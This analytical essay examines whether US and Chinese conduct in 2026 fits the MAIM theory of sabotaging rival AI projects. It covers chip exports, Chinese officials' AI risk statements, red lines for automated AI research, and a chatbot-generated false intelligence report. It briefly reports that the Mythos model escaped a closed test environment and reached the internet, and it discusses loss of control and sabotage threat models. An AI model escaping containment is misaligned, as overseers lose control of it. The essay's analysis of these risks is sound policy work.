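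In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, reports that BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

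All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they got their licences, but Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. Agencies took very different views of Alibaba. Within a year, one part of the government let it buy 75,000 advanced chips, the Pentagon added it to the list, and three other agencies accused it of copying American AI on an industrial scale.

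If all the approved chips were as powerful as an H100, they would equal about a fifth to a third of China's total computing power, depending on the estimate of that total. By the simple formula, that much extra hardware would give China five to eight weeks of progress. The gain is modest for a whole country but large compared with an American lead of two to seven months. A government that expected the lead to decide its survival would be very unlikely to give up several weeks of it for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

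Few of the chips arrived. The released records list the entries as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first significant deliveries came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes these deliveries as too late to win back much of the market.

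*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in November it had stopped shipping these chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. If each chip cost about $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, with roughly the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus. Shipments are weak evidence of American fears because China's import rules also limited them. The approvals are better evidence of what the US government was willing to accept.

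### The case for selling

The administration mainly argued that China would be less dangerous if it depended on American chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. He played down the risk by describing the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. On this view, every sale takes business from Huawei, gives Nvidia more to spend on research, and lets Washington later threaten to cut off the supply.

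The argument for selling chips to China is reasonable if Chinese AI is a competitor or a manageable security risk. Licensed sales also leave records of which Chinese company bought how many chips, whereas smuggled chips may be impossible to track, though supporters rarely stress this benefit. The argument is weak if Chinese AI is an unacceptable threat, because cutting off supplies would limit only future growth. A chip that Nvidia delivers in 2026 can still train models in 2028, whatever Washington decides in the meantime. Officials would also have to recognise a dangerous project early enough for a cutoff to matter, which is difficult from outside. The assurance that China would get only old chips had also weakened by December 2025, when Trump approved a chip just one generation behind Nvidia's best.

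A government could sell the chips and still consider a Chinese superintelligence intolerable if it believed that one was many years away or that the United States was certain to build one first. MAIM's premise could then still prove true later, but Washington would have little reason to attack anything in 2026.

US officials disagreed about the sales, so the sales don't necessarily reflect a single American view. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Some of the objectors may have feared Chinese AI much more than Kessler did. But they didn't prevail on sales licences, so it is hard to believe that they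 could have won approval for sabotage.

The November 2026 rule, by contrast, tightened export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best Nvidia chips had been renting them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule could affect far more Chinese computing power than the H200 deliveries did, although the government could still grant licences.

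The government said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing restrictions. The announcement attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the push came from outside Kessler's bureau. It also repeats the commercial argument, promising to promote American technology worldwide while keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security. The government was treating the matter as a security risk, and the announcement doesn't name any Chinese project that the United States could not allow to succeed.

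## How the Chinese government described and treated American AI

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American AI models in an article published on 13 September 2026. His ministry runs China's civilian spies and secret police, so it would probably have a large part in any sabotage of an American AI project. He presented American AI as a security risk, which is more serious than a competitor but less serious than a threat warranting attack. Other Chinese officials mostly presented it as a competitor.

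### Chen's six risks

Chen wrote for the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reproduced his opening, which calls AI the "main battlefield" of global technological competition. The Chinese text of the six risks is in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026). In Chen's order, they are:

1. Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
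2. AI is transforming cyberattack and defence, as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber show.
3. AI helps foreign spies collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by entering it into foreign AI products.
4. Countries with an advantage in AI cite national security to withhold technology, using trade blacklists, export controls, industry standards and closed-source models.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions make society harder to govern.
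6. AI is changing warfare, and whoever can perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. Chen's example is the war of the United States and Israel against Iran.

Chen words the second risk more mildly than some headlines about it. He presents the two models as a sign that AI is making it much faster to find software flaws and write malicious programs. He writes that "some countries and organisations" can find flaws in bulk and link them into attacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, also found no example of an attack in Chen's article.

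None of the six risks is a strategic monopoly. The sixth comes closest, but it concerns holding the initiative on a battlefield, which is much less than being able to dictate to a nuclear power. The fourth directly concerns the American lead. Chen complains there that the United States uses its lead to hold China back, but does not say that the lead will soon become unbeatable.

The first risk concerns the survival of Communist Party rule, which Delaney included in his definition of disempowerment. But Chen fears propaganda made with tools that were already cheap and widely available in 2026. Sabotaging an American training run would not reduce that danger, because a hostile group could make the same deepfakes with a Chinese open-weight model.

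A security minister has good reason to describe foreign threats in strong terms. If Chen's ministry had wanted to warn party officials that American superintelligence could end Chinese independence, this article would have been a natural place to start. But Chen may have reserved the subject for secret documents, so its absence from the list is only moderate evidence that it was not a priority.

### The response Chen called for

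China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted government departments to coordinate better and review AI products more strictly. He proposed a new supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. He also asked for research into AI trends and underlying technology, including chips and software, and for laws covering AI from research to use. He opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers" and called for a fair international system of AI rules.

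Almost all of what Chen proposed would happen inside China. Research into where AI is heading could include watching American laboratories, and an early-warning system might one day detect a dangerous foreign project as well as a faulty Chinese product. But Chen did not propose to slow, disrupt or threaten any American developer. Martin adds that Chen did not discuss China's offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. A spy chief would be unlikely to announce covert sabotage in a regulator's journal, so the article is better evidence of the fears Beijing was willing to share than of its secret plans.

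China Daily's English account does not name the two models or mention the United States. Foreign reporters had already found the names in the Chinese text, so leaving them out did not keep them secret. But the omission suggests that the newspaper, which the government uses to address foreigners, was not trying to warn Washington.

### What changed after 2023

Some of Chen's concerns were old. In October 2023 the Chinese government published its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which opposed using superiority in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's political system, a concern very close to Chen's first risk. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), Chen reviewed ten years of Xi Jinping's security doctrine and called for more technological self-reliance and better ways to counter sanctions.

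Xi set out the main policy at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own technology and put practical applications first. Li's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* reports that he also told the leadership to "face up to gaps, redouble efforts".

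That phrase is an admission that China was behind, but it also implies that China could catch up by working harder. MAIM assumes that a lagging state would believe the opposite. If the leader were about to begin an intelligence recursion, redoubled effort might not be enough, and the lagging state would have to consider sabotage.

By June 2026 the tone was more anxious. A People's Daily essay, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), called AI a "key variable" for national security. People's Daily is the party's newspaper, so its essays usually stay close to approved language, though they are not government decisions. Three months later, Chen named specific American models.

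Chinese officials' statements changed after 2023 mostly by becoming more specific. Officials had objected in general terms to foreign powers misusing AI. By late 2026 the head of state security was pointing to particular products and their ability to hack, though he still described a risk for the government to manage.

The foreign ministry was milder throughout, and sounded like a rather confident competitor. When American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the United States to stop "smearing China". She also said in that reply that both countries were major AI powers and "should strengthen cooperation", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

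Chinese complaints about export controls were sharper, but they were about fairness. InternetUA's *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики* (2026), a Ukrainian report, connects Chen's fourth risk to a July 2026 speech in which Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security. Beijing was accusing Washington of using safety as an excuse to keep China technologically behind. Having made this accusation in public would make it awkward for Beijing to argue later that some AI research is so dangerous that other states may stop it by force.

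### Official texts on loss of control

Under MAIM, a second reason for states to sabotage a rival's AI is that the rival might lose control of it. Chinese officials took this possibility seriously early, at least in official documents. The Chinese standards committee TC260 issued the first national guidance on AI safety, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, in 2024. Colliander (2026), in *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, reports that Chinese safety frameworks had included catastrophic loss of control for two years by the time Chen's article came out.

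The CAC released version 3.0 the day after the article. Martin reports that it focuses on autonomous agents and robots and lists "loss of control" as a core risk. According to Sun Ruiting's *筑牢国家网络安全屏障* (2026), a commentary in the party newspaper Guangming Daily, version 3.0 calls on developers to check training data, test whether a model's values match human ones, and monitor the model continuously after release.

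These instructions for Chinese companies are guidance, not law. They show that officials think AI could escape human control but treat this as a problem that a careful developer can manage. A government could hold that view and still fear that American developers were careless. Mythos would have been a good example, because Anthropic itself disclosed that the model had escaped from a closed test environment and connected to the internet, as CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* recounts. But in his six risks, Chen cites Mythos only for what an attacker can do with it.

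### Reactions to Mythos

The fear of attackers is understandable. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, but gave a version of it to a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. CFR calls this group, Project Glasswing, an elite and limited consortium. Chinese companies had no such help, so a flaw that Mythos found in software used in both countries could remain unfixed in China after American companies had repaired their own systems.

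Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Chinese officials were privately anxious that the model could become an offensive cyberweapon. The report appeared in August, more than a month before Chen's article, and is consistent with what he wrote publicly. But private anxiety is hard for a reporter to measure, and it may have differed a lot between departments.

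The strongest language came from a businessman, Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360. He told a conference in June that Mythos amounted to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and had already created a new strategic deterrent. *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (财经网, 2026), which carried the company's publicity, gives his reasoning. He said that for twenty years foreign state hackers could see into Chinese networks while the Chinese could not see them. AI would bring a second period of one-way visibility, he argued, because an attacker could run many hacking agents at once against a handful of human experts. He warned that Chinese systems would look like a sieve to such an attacker.

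Zhou also had a commercial interest in the threat he described. At the same event, he launched a flaw-finding system that he said matched Mythos. It had found 3,432 flaws, and regulators had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. Some of the others may have been waiting for review, but the figures don't establish that 360 had matched Mythos, and Zhou doesn't speak for the government.

His comparison with nuclear weapons is still useful because it reverses the direction of deterrence in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to deter the United States by threatening its AI projects, while Zhou thought that the American model was deterring China. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they have a stronger motive to stop the next such model, but also more to fear if they try. If China attacked Anthropic, American hackers could use Anthropic's best tools to retaliate against networks that Zhou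 considers full of vulnerabilities.

China's motive to start a conflict over American AI may also weaken. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. If that gap also applied to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, a Chinese equivalent would have been expected in October or November. The gap could be longer for an unusually large advance, but a state that expects to have the same capability within a year has much less reason to start a conflict over it.

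### The rejection of a slowdown

Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed American calls to slow AI development at about the time Chen's article appeared. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) attributes these calls to leading American laboratories, which wanted a coordinated slowdown. President Trump had not accepted the idea either; AFP quotes him replying that the United States led China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way".

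China could find the American lead intolerable and still not welcome a coordinated slowdown, because the slowdown would restrain China as well as the United States. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead and China would give up its chance to catch up. China might also have to accept inspections while American export controls continued.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China worries that others will use security "as a tool to restrict its technological development". A government that suspected this would reject a slowdown whether or not it believed in superintelligence. Still, the refusal shows that in September 2026 Chinese leaders did not consider the danger from AI urgent enough to accept limits on their own companies.

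Sun also thought the two governments were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of AI risks, which made cooperation more urgent. He spoke shortly before Xi and Trump were due to meet, and did not mention sabotage or threats of it. AFP lists shared safety tests and crisis alert systems as possible forms of cooperation, but adds that fierce competition might undermine them.

### Whether Chinese leaders expect superintelligence

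Sabotage makes sense for Beijing only if its leaders expect something like superintelligence and think the United States could reach it first by a decisive margin. A leader who expects superintelligence within five years, but also expects China to have it three months after the Americans, may see no need for sabotage.

Xi came closest to the subject in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) quotes him asking how humans should live with machines once machines "begin to think", and how to guarantee security when algorithms take part in decisions. Xi clearly thought AI could become more than another industrial technology, but his questions were about humanity and machines, and he did not describe a race that one country would win.

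The sceptical reading is that Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a way to make the economy and the state work better. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told AFP that the government treats AI as a general-purpose technology and "not a 'god-in-a-box'". He said it sees AI as similar to electricity or the car, which brought huge benefits and which governments learned to regulate.

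Much official policy fits this description. According to Cowhig's (2026) summary, the "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The opening of Chen's article, translated by Cowhig, describes AI as a strategic industry that drives growth in other fields. If the gains come from using AI widely, being a few months behind the best American model does China little harm.

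The view that Beijing was alarmed relies on changes during 2026. Tse himself told AFP that recent leaps in capability, incidents that served as warning shots and "a worrying pace of AI development through automation" had all made AI a higher priority for the government. Automated AI development matters most for MAIM because it could lead to an intelligence recursion. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, thought that agents hacking without human oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns. A small team of programmers in California had recently said that it used AI to build a worm that could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, which much of daily life in China depends on.

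These two readings are more compatible than they seem. A government can regard AI as something like electricity and still be alarmed when a foreign company's model can break into its power grid. But the evidence of alarm doesn't show that the government fears a permanent American lead. Chen wrote about hacking, propaganda and spying. Tse's remark about automation is a well-informed outsider's account of what motivated the government, not an official's statement.

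Delaney predicted that Chinese officials would become much more aware of AI's importance but would be slow to accept speculation about total domination. The record up to December 2026 fits both predictions. He also gave a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment when the United States is about to develop superintelligence alone, and officials could still come to expect this. But 70% would be much too high an estimate of the chance that Chinese leaders already believed it in 2026.

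Public silence is also weaker evidence of calm in China than in the United States. Xu said that Chinese debates about AI safety "don't get litigated or go viral in public". American officials leak, testify to Congress and contradict each other in interviews, so a widespread fear in Washington would probably become public. Chinese leaders could discuss an American intelligence recursion for months without outsiders hearing of it. They also have reason to sound confident, because admitting that a rival might soon become unbeatable would undermine their message of self-reliance and encourage the rival to hurry.

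### How China acted

China's leaders could hide their fears more easily than they could hide their industrial policy. They publicly supported open-weight models, restricted American chips and made a large effort to defend Chinese networks.

Releasing open-weight models suits a country that wants influence and is trying to catch up. Martin reports that analysts see the models partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and shape technical standards abroad. Chen called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries close the "intelligence gap". In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had promoted, according to Xinhua's *中国推动人工智能全球治理迈向体系化新阶段* (2026). China let its companies publish models that American analysts could download and test, though a state that expected one decisive race would have good reason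 to keep its best models secret.

Beijing's treatment of American chips is even harder to reconcile with fear of an imminent American victory. Washington approved about 880,000 advanced chips for sale to China, but few arrived, partly because Beijing required case-by-case import licences. If those licences kept out half of the approved chips, and each chip was as powerful as an H100, the simple formula implies that China lost about three to four weeks of progress, depending on which estimate of its total computing power is right. A government that thought it had a year or two to avoid subjugation would be very unlikely to accept that delay.

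It might do so if it expected the contest to last much longer and wanted to avoid the dependence on American chips that Lutnick hoped to create. Chen's call for research into chips is consistent with that expectation. Beijing could also have feared that American chips contained hidden functions. That would be a fear of sabotage, though by Americans against Chinese projects.

The defensive effort began before Chen's article. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies published a policy on AI agents that called for security rules covering every stage from development to maintenance, and for a system to share warnings about the agents' suppliers. Economic Daily's *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026) describes the policy and quotes Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, who said that AI-driven attacks were reshaping the country's whole system of network security. One Chinese security company sold an AI that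 imitates hackers to help customers find their own weaknesses. Zhou's company, openly imitating Project Glasswing, offered its tools to operators of critical infrastructure and to makers of Chinese chips and operating systems.

A state that took Chen's second risk seriously would be expected to take these measures. They reduce the harm that an American model could do without interfering with the model or its developer. They also have an offensive use, because an AI that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack. Chinese state hackers were preparing to disrupt American infrastructure long before Mythos, and leaked documents that Martin mentions appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on infrastructure in neighbouring countries. These preparations would help China sabotage a data center, but ordinary military planning explains them just as well.

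China's public conduct in 2026 therefore looks mostly like that of a state trying to catch up and defend itself. Its hackers could also have been preparing to disable American AI projects without leaving any public trace, since this would require few resources and no change in Beijing's policy on chips or open models. But leaders relying on sabotage to avoid defeat would probably also want every chip they could get, in case the sabotage failed.

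## Red lines, warnings and the risk of misreading

A government that wants a rival to stop an AI project without attacking it must first make clear which kind of work would provoke an attack. Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about whether any event in AI development is distinct enough to serve as that trigger. By late 2026 they had some evidence to debate, because developers had begun to publish how much of their research was done by AI.

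### The dispute over a trigger

Wildeford and Delaney point out that under nuclear deterrence, the established nuclear powers tolerate each other's missiles and respond only to a launch, which is hard to mistake for routine activity. AI has no equivalent of a launch. They call this a "salami slicing problem", because a developer could advance in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war.

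Abecassis makes the same objection in his essay for MIRI, with more detail about the research. AI's help to researchers grows gradually, so there is no clear point at which assistance becomes automation. Developers can also get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a model that programs better is probably better at designing its successor. A ban on the second ability would therefore catch a lot of ordinary commercial work. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from outside, when even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a narrow task such as finding software flaws. Developers can also add abilities after training by giving the model better tools.

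In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks had proposed basing the red line on an activity, such as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja repeated the proposal in September 2025, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were doing this. This deals with part of the problem, because a spy inside a laboratory could notice that people had stopped directing the research even without knowing how capable each AI system was.

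Abecassis thinks the line comes too late. Once a rival has deployed systems capable of a recursion, other governments have almost no margin for error, and some researchers think a recursion could outrun any response. The condition for a response is simple:

time to detect + time to decide + time to attack < time from recursion to superintelligence.

Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion would take months to years, detection alone could take several months. If a recursion took six months and became public after four, as Anthropic's August 2026 model did, a government that relied on public disclosures would have two months left to decide and act.

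If recursion proves too close to superintelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce earlier lines. Abecassis had already called this kind of reasoning circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to win the right to inspect, but couldn't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Outsiders can see both, but a line there would also delay many uses of AI that neither government wants to give up.

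Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague red line can still deter, as they think the American threat of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack does. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct restrain people without defining the word. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack over "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations, because the term has too little meaning. If talks fail, they say, a small act of sabotage can show the rival that it has crossed a line.

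These comparisons help less than they seem to. Hackers who shut down a country's power grid know that they are doing something hostile, even if they can't predict the penalty. Similarly, Washington leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan, but everyone would recognise an invasion. With AI, it could also be unclear whether the developer had done anything hostile. A company that hands another tenth of its research to AI systems probably thinks of this as higher productivity. The word "reasonable" also restrains people partly because courts have decided many cases about it, and no government has a comparable record on AI research. And a small act of sabotage works as a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage.

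### How close developers came in 2026

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work.

By Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, this was not a recursion, since fully autonomous research has no human supervisors. But the speed of the change shows how hard the line would be to enforce. Suppose Claude led exactly 1% of the work in February. The odds of Claude leading a given piece of work then rose from 1:99 to 26:74, about 35-fold, in six months. Another 35-fold rise would bring them to roughly 12:1, or a 92% share, in February 2027. On this path, Claude's share would rise from about a quarter to nearly all of the work in six months without any month standing out, and it would never quite reach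 100%. This only illustrates the difficulty, since two data points can't support a forecast.

A rival that waited until AI research was fully automated might wait too long. If it set the threshold at 50% or 80% automation instead, it would have to tell the developer the threshold and how it planned to measure it. A company could also let AI systems do all the research while keeping a few people to approve the plans, then truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous.

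Google DeepMind's statements were harder to interpret. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

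Both accounts could be true. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer work, or using the term for any AI that helps to build its successor, which is much broader than an intelligence recursion. But a foreign official trying to tell whether Google DeepMind was approaching the line would have got nearly opposite impressions from the same company within two months. The published figures are also hard to combine, because Anthropic estimated who led its research and Google DeepMind counted code changes that involved a person.

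Full autonomy may also come too late to serve as the trigger. METR tentatively attributed most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to help from AI that people were still supervising. If that is right, a rival could fall far behind before any developer reached full autonomy. States care about the gap in capability, and full autonomy is only a rough guide to when that gap will open.

### Whether any government gave a warning

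Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, so a government that objected could have learned of those plans without spies. Yet in their main statements about AI in the autumn of 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing threatened to sabotage a rival that automated its research. The American agencies complained about copying, and Chen Yixin named two American models because they could help hackers. Either government may have sent a private warning, or a less prominent official may have given one that attracted little attention.

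Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned about automated research in a statement on 30 November titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He said that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and he wanted an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He was addressing every country about a common danger, whereas a government that wants to deter a particular project has to address its owner and threaten a penalty.

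### What the absence of threats can show

Governments may have made no visible threats because they aren't willing to attempt sabotage. Or they may be willing but not think anyone has reached the point that would justify it. The lack of visible threats is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other, as some illustrative numbers show.

| Case | Probability beforehand | Chance of silence in this case | Product | Probability after silence |
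|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Willing, line not reached | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.46 |
| Willing, line reached | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.07 |
| Unwilling | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.392 | 0.47 |

The products add up to 0.832, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Silence sharply lowers the probability that the government is willing and believes its rival has crossed the line, because such a government would probably say something. Silence barely changes the relative probabilities of the other two cases, and the total probability that the government is willing falls only from 60% to 53%.

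The result would be quite different if everyone agreed that a rival had crossed the line. The first case would drop out. Starting again from a 60% chance of willingness, silence would reduce it to

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 0.31.

Silence in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against MAIM, though silence during an acknowledged recursion would be strong evidence. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether governments deliver threats publicly or in secret. If a willing government would usually warn its rival in secret, the chance of public silence in the second case might be 0.7 instead of 0.3, and silence would then lower the probability of that case only from 20% to 15%.

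Anthropic's figures don't seem to fit another explanation that a supporter of MAIM could offer, that nobody has had to threaten developers because fear of sabotage has kept them short of the line. A company that feared punishment for automating its research would be unlikely to go from less than 1% to 26% in six months and then publish the number.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Washington and Beijing talked about AI throughout 2026, which gave them several chances to agree on a threshold. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. By August some Chinese officials were privately raising forms of arms control for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although nobody knew how it might work. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security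 Council official, told the newspaper that China wouldn't engage on nuclear arms or missile defence but seemed more interested in engaging on AI. He thought the Chinese had realised that a gap in capability might favour the United States.

Medeiros's account fits one part of the argument for MAIM, since a state that fears a rival's lead has a reason to seek limits on that lead. But Beijing proposed talks, and in September it rejected a coordinated slowdown.

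American and Chinese teams discussed AI again just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit on 24 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the unresolved questions.

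The two governments used different names for the subject. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

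The difference in usage matters because MAIM depends on distinguishing superintelligence from other AI. By the White House's usage, a customer-service chatbot is super intelligence. An American official who told Beijing that China must not build super intelligence would therefore have to specify which AI systems the warning covered.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the incident channel to let each government quickly notify the other when one of its own models caused a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a warning would go from the country whose model caused the incident to the country that might be harmed. Deterring a project requires a warning in the other direction, from the government that feels threatened to the government whose companies are running the project. The two governments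 could use their dialogue for this, but the published results don't commit them to discussing sabotage or the kinds of research that might provoke it.

By mid-November the two governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Bessent also expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary didn't list either topic.

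Xi came closest to naming a limit when he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A laboratory in which AI systems designed their successors without human supervision would arguably not meet that standard. But Xi presented human control as a common aim and didn't say what China would do if an American company failed to maintain it. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

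BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement, but a short item on a financial news site is thin evidence for an agreement between governments. The item also says that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Given how Trump uses the word, they may have been talking about AI in general.

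### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that falsely described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, broke the story, relying on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

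*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which made them look as if they came from a normal process. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying or, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

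The US military came close to acting. In passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials cancelled the operation just before it began, when they finally looked more closely at the report. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions.

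The most worrying detail for MAIM is that the mistake concerned a familiar danger. Governments have decades of experience with nuclear smuggling and can physically inspect a ship's cargo. An agency looking for an intelligence recursion would have no such experience and would have to rely on fragmentary evidence such as power use, intercepted messages and a company's vague public statements. Analysts who asked a chatbot to combine that evidence could get a confident, well-formatted but wrong answer.

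Rare dangers make the problem worse. Suppose that one in 100 suspected projects really is a recursion, and that analysts flag 90% of the real ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged project is real is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

Arnold's false positives would then outnumber correct alarms by more than five to one. But if a missed bid for dominance would do ten times the harm of a mistaken attack, the threshold for attacking is a one-in-ten chance that the alarm is correct, and 15% is above that.

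A second check of the same quality would raise the probability to 77% if it confirmed the first, or lower it to about 2% if it didn't. These figures assume that the two checks are independent. In the ship case, the analyst's second use of AI made the report more persuasive but added no evidence about the cargo.

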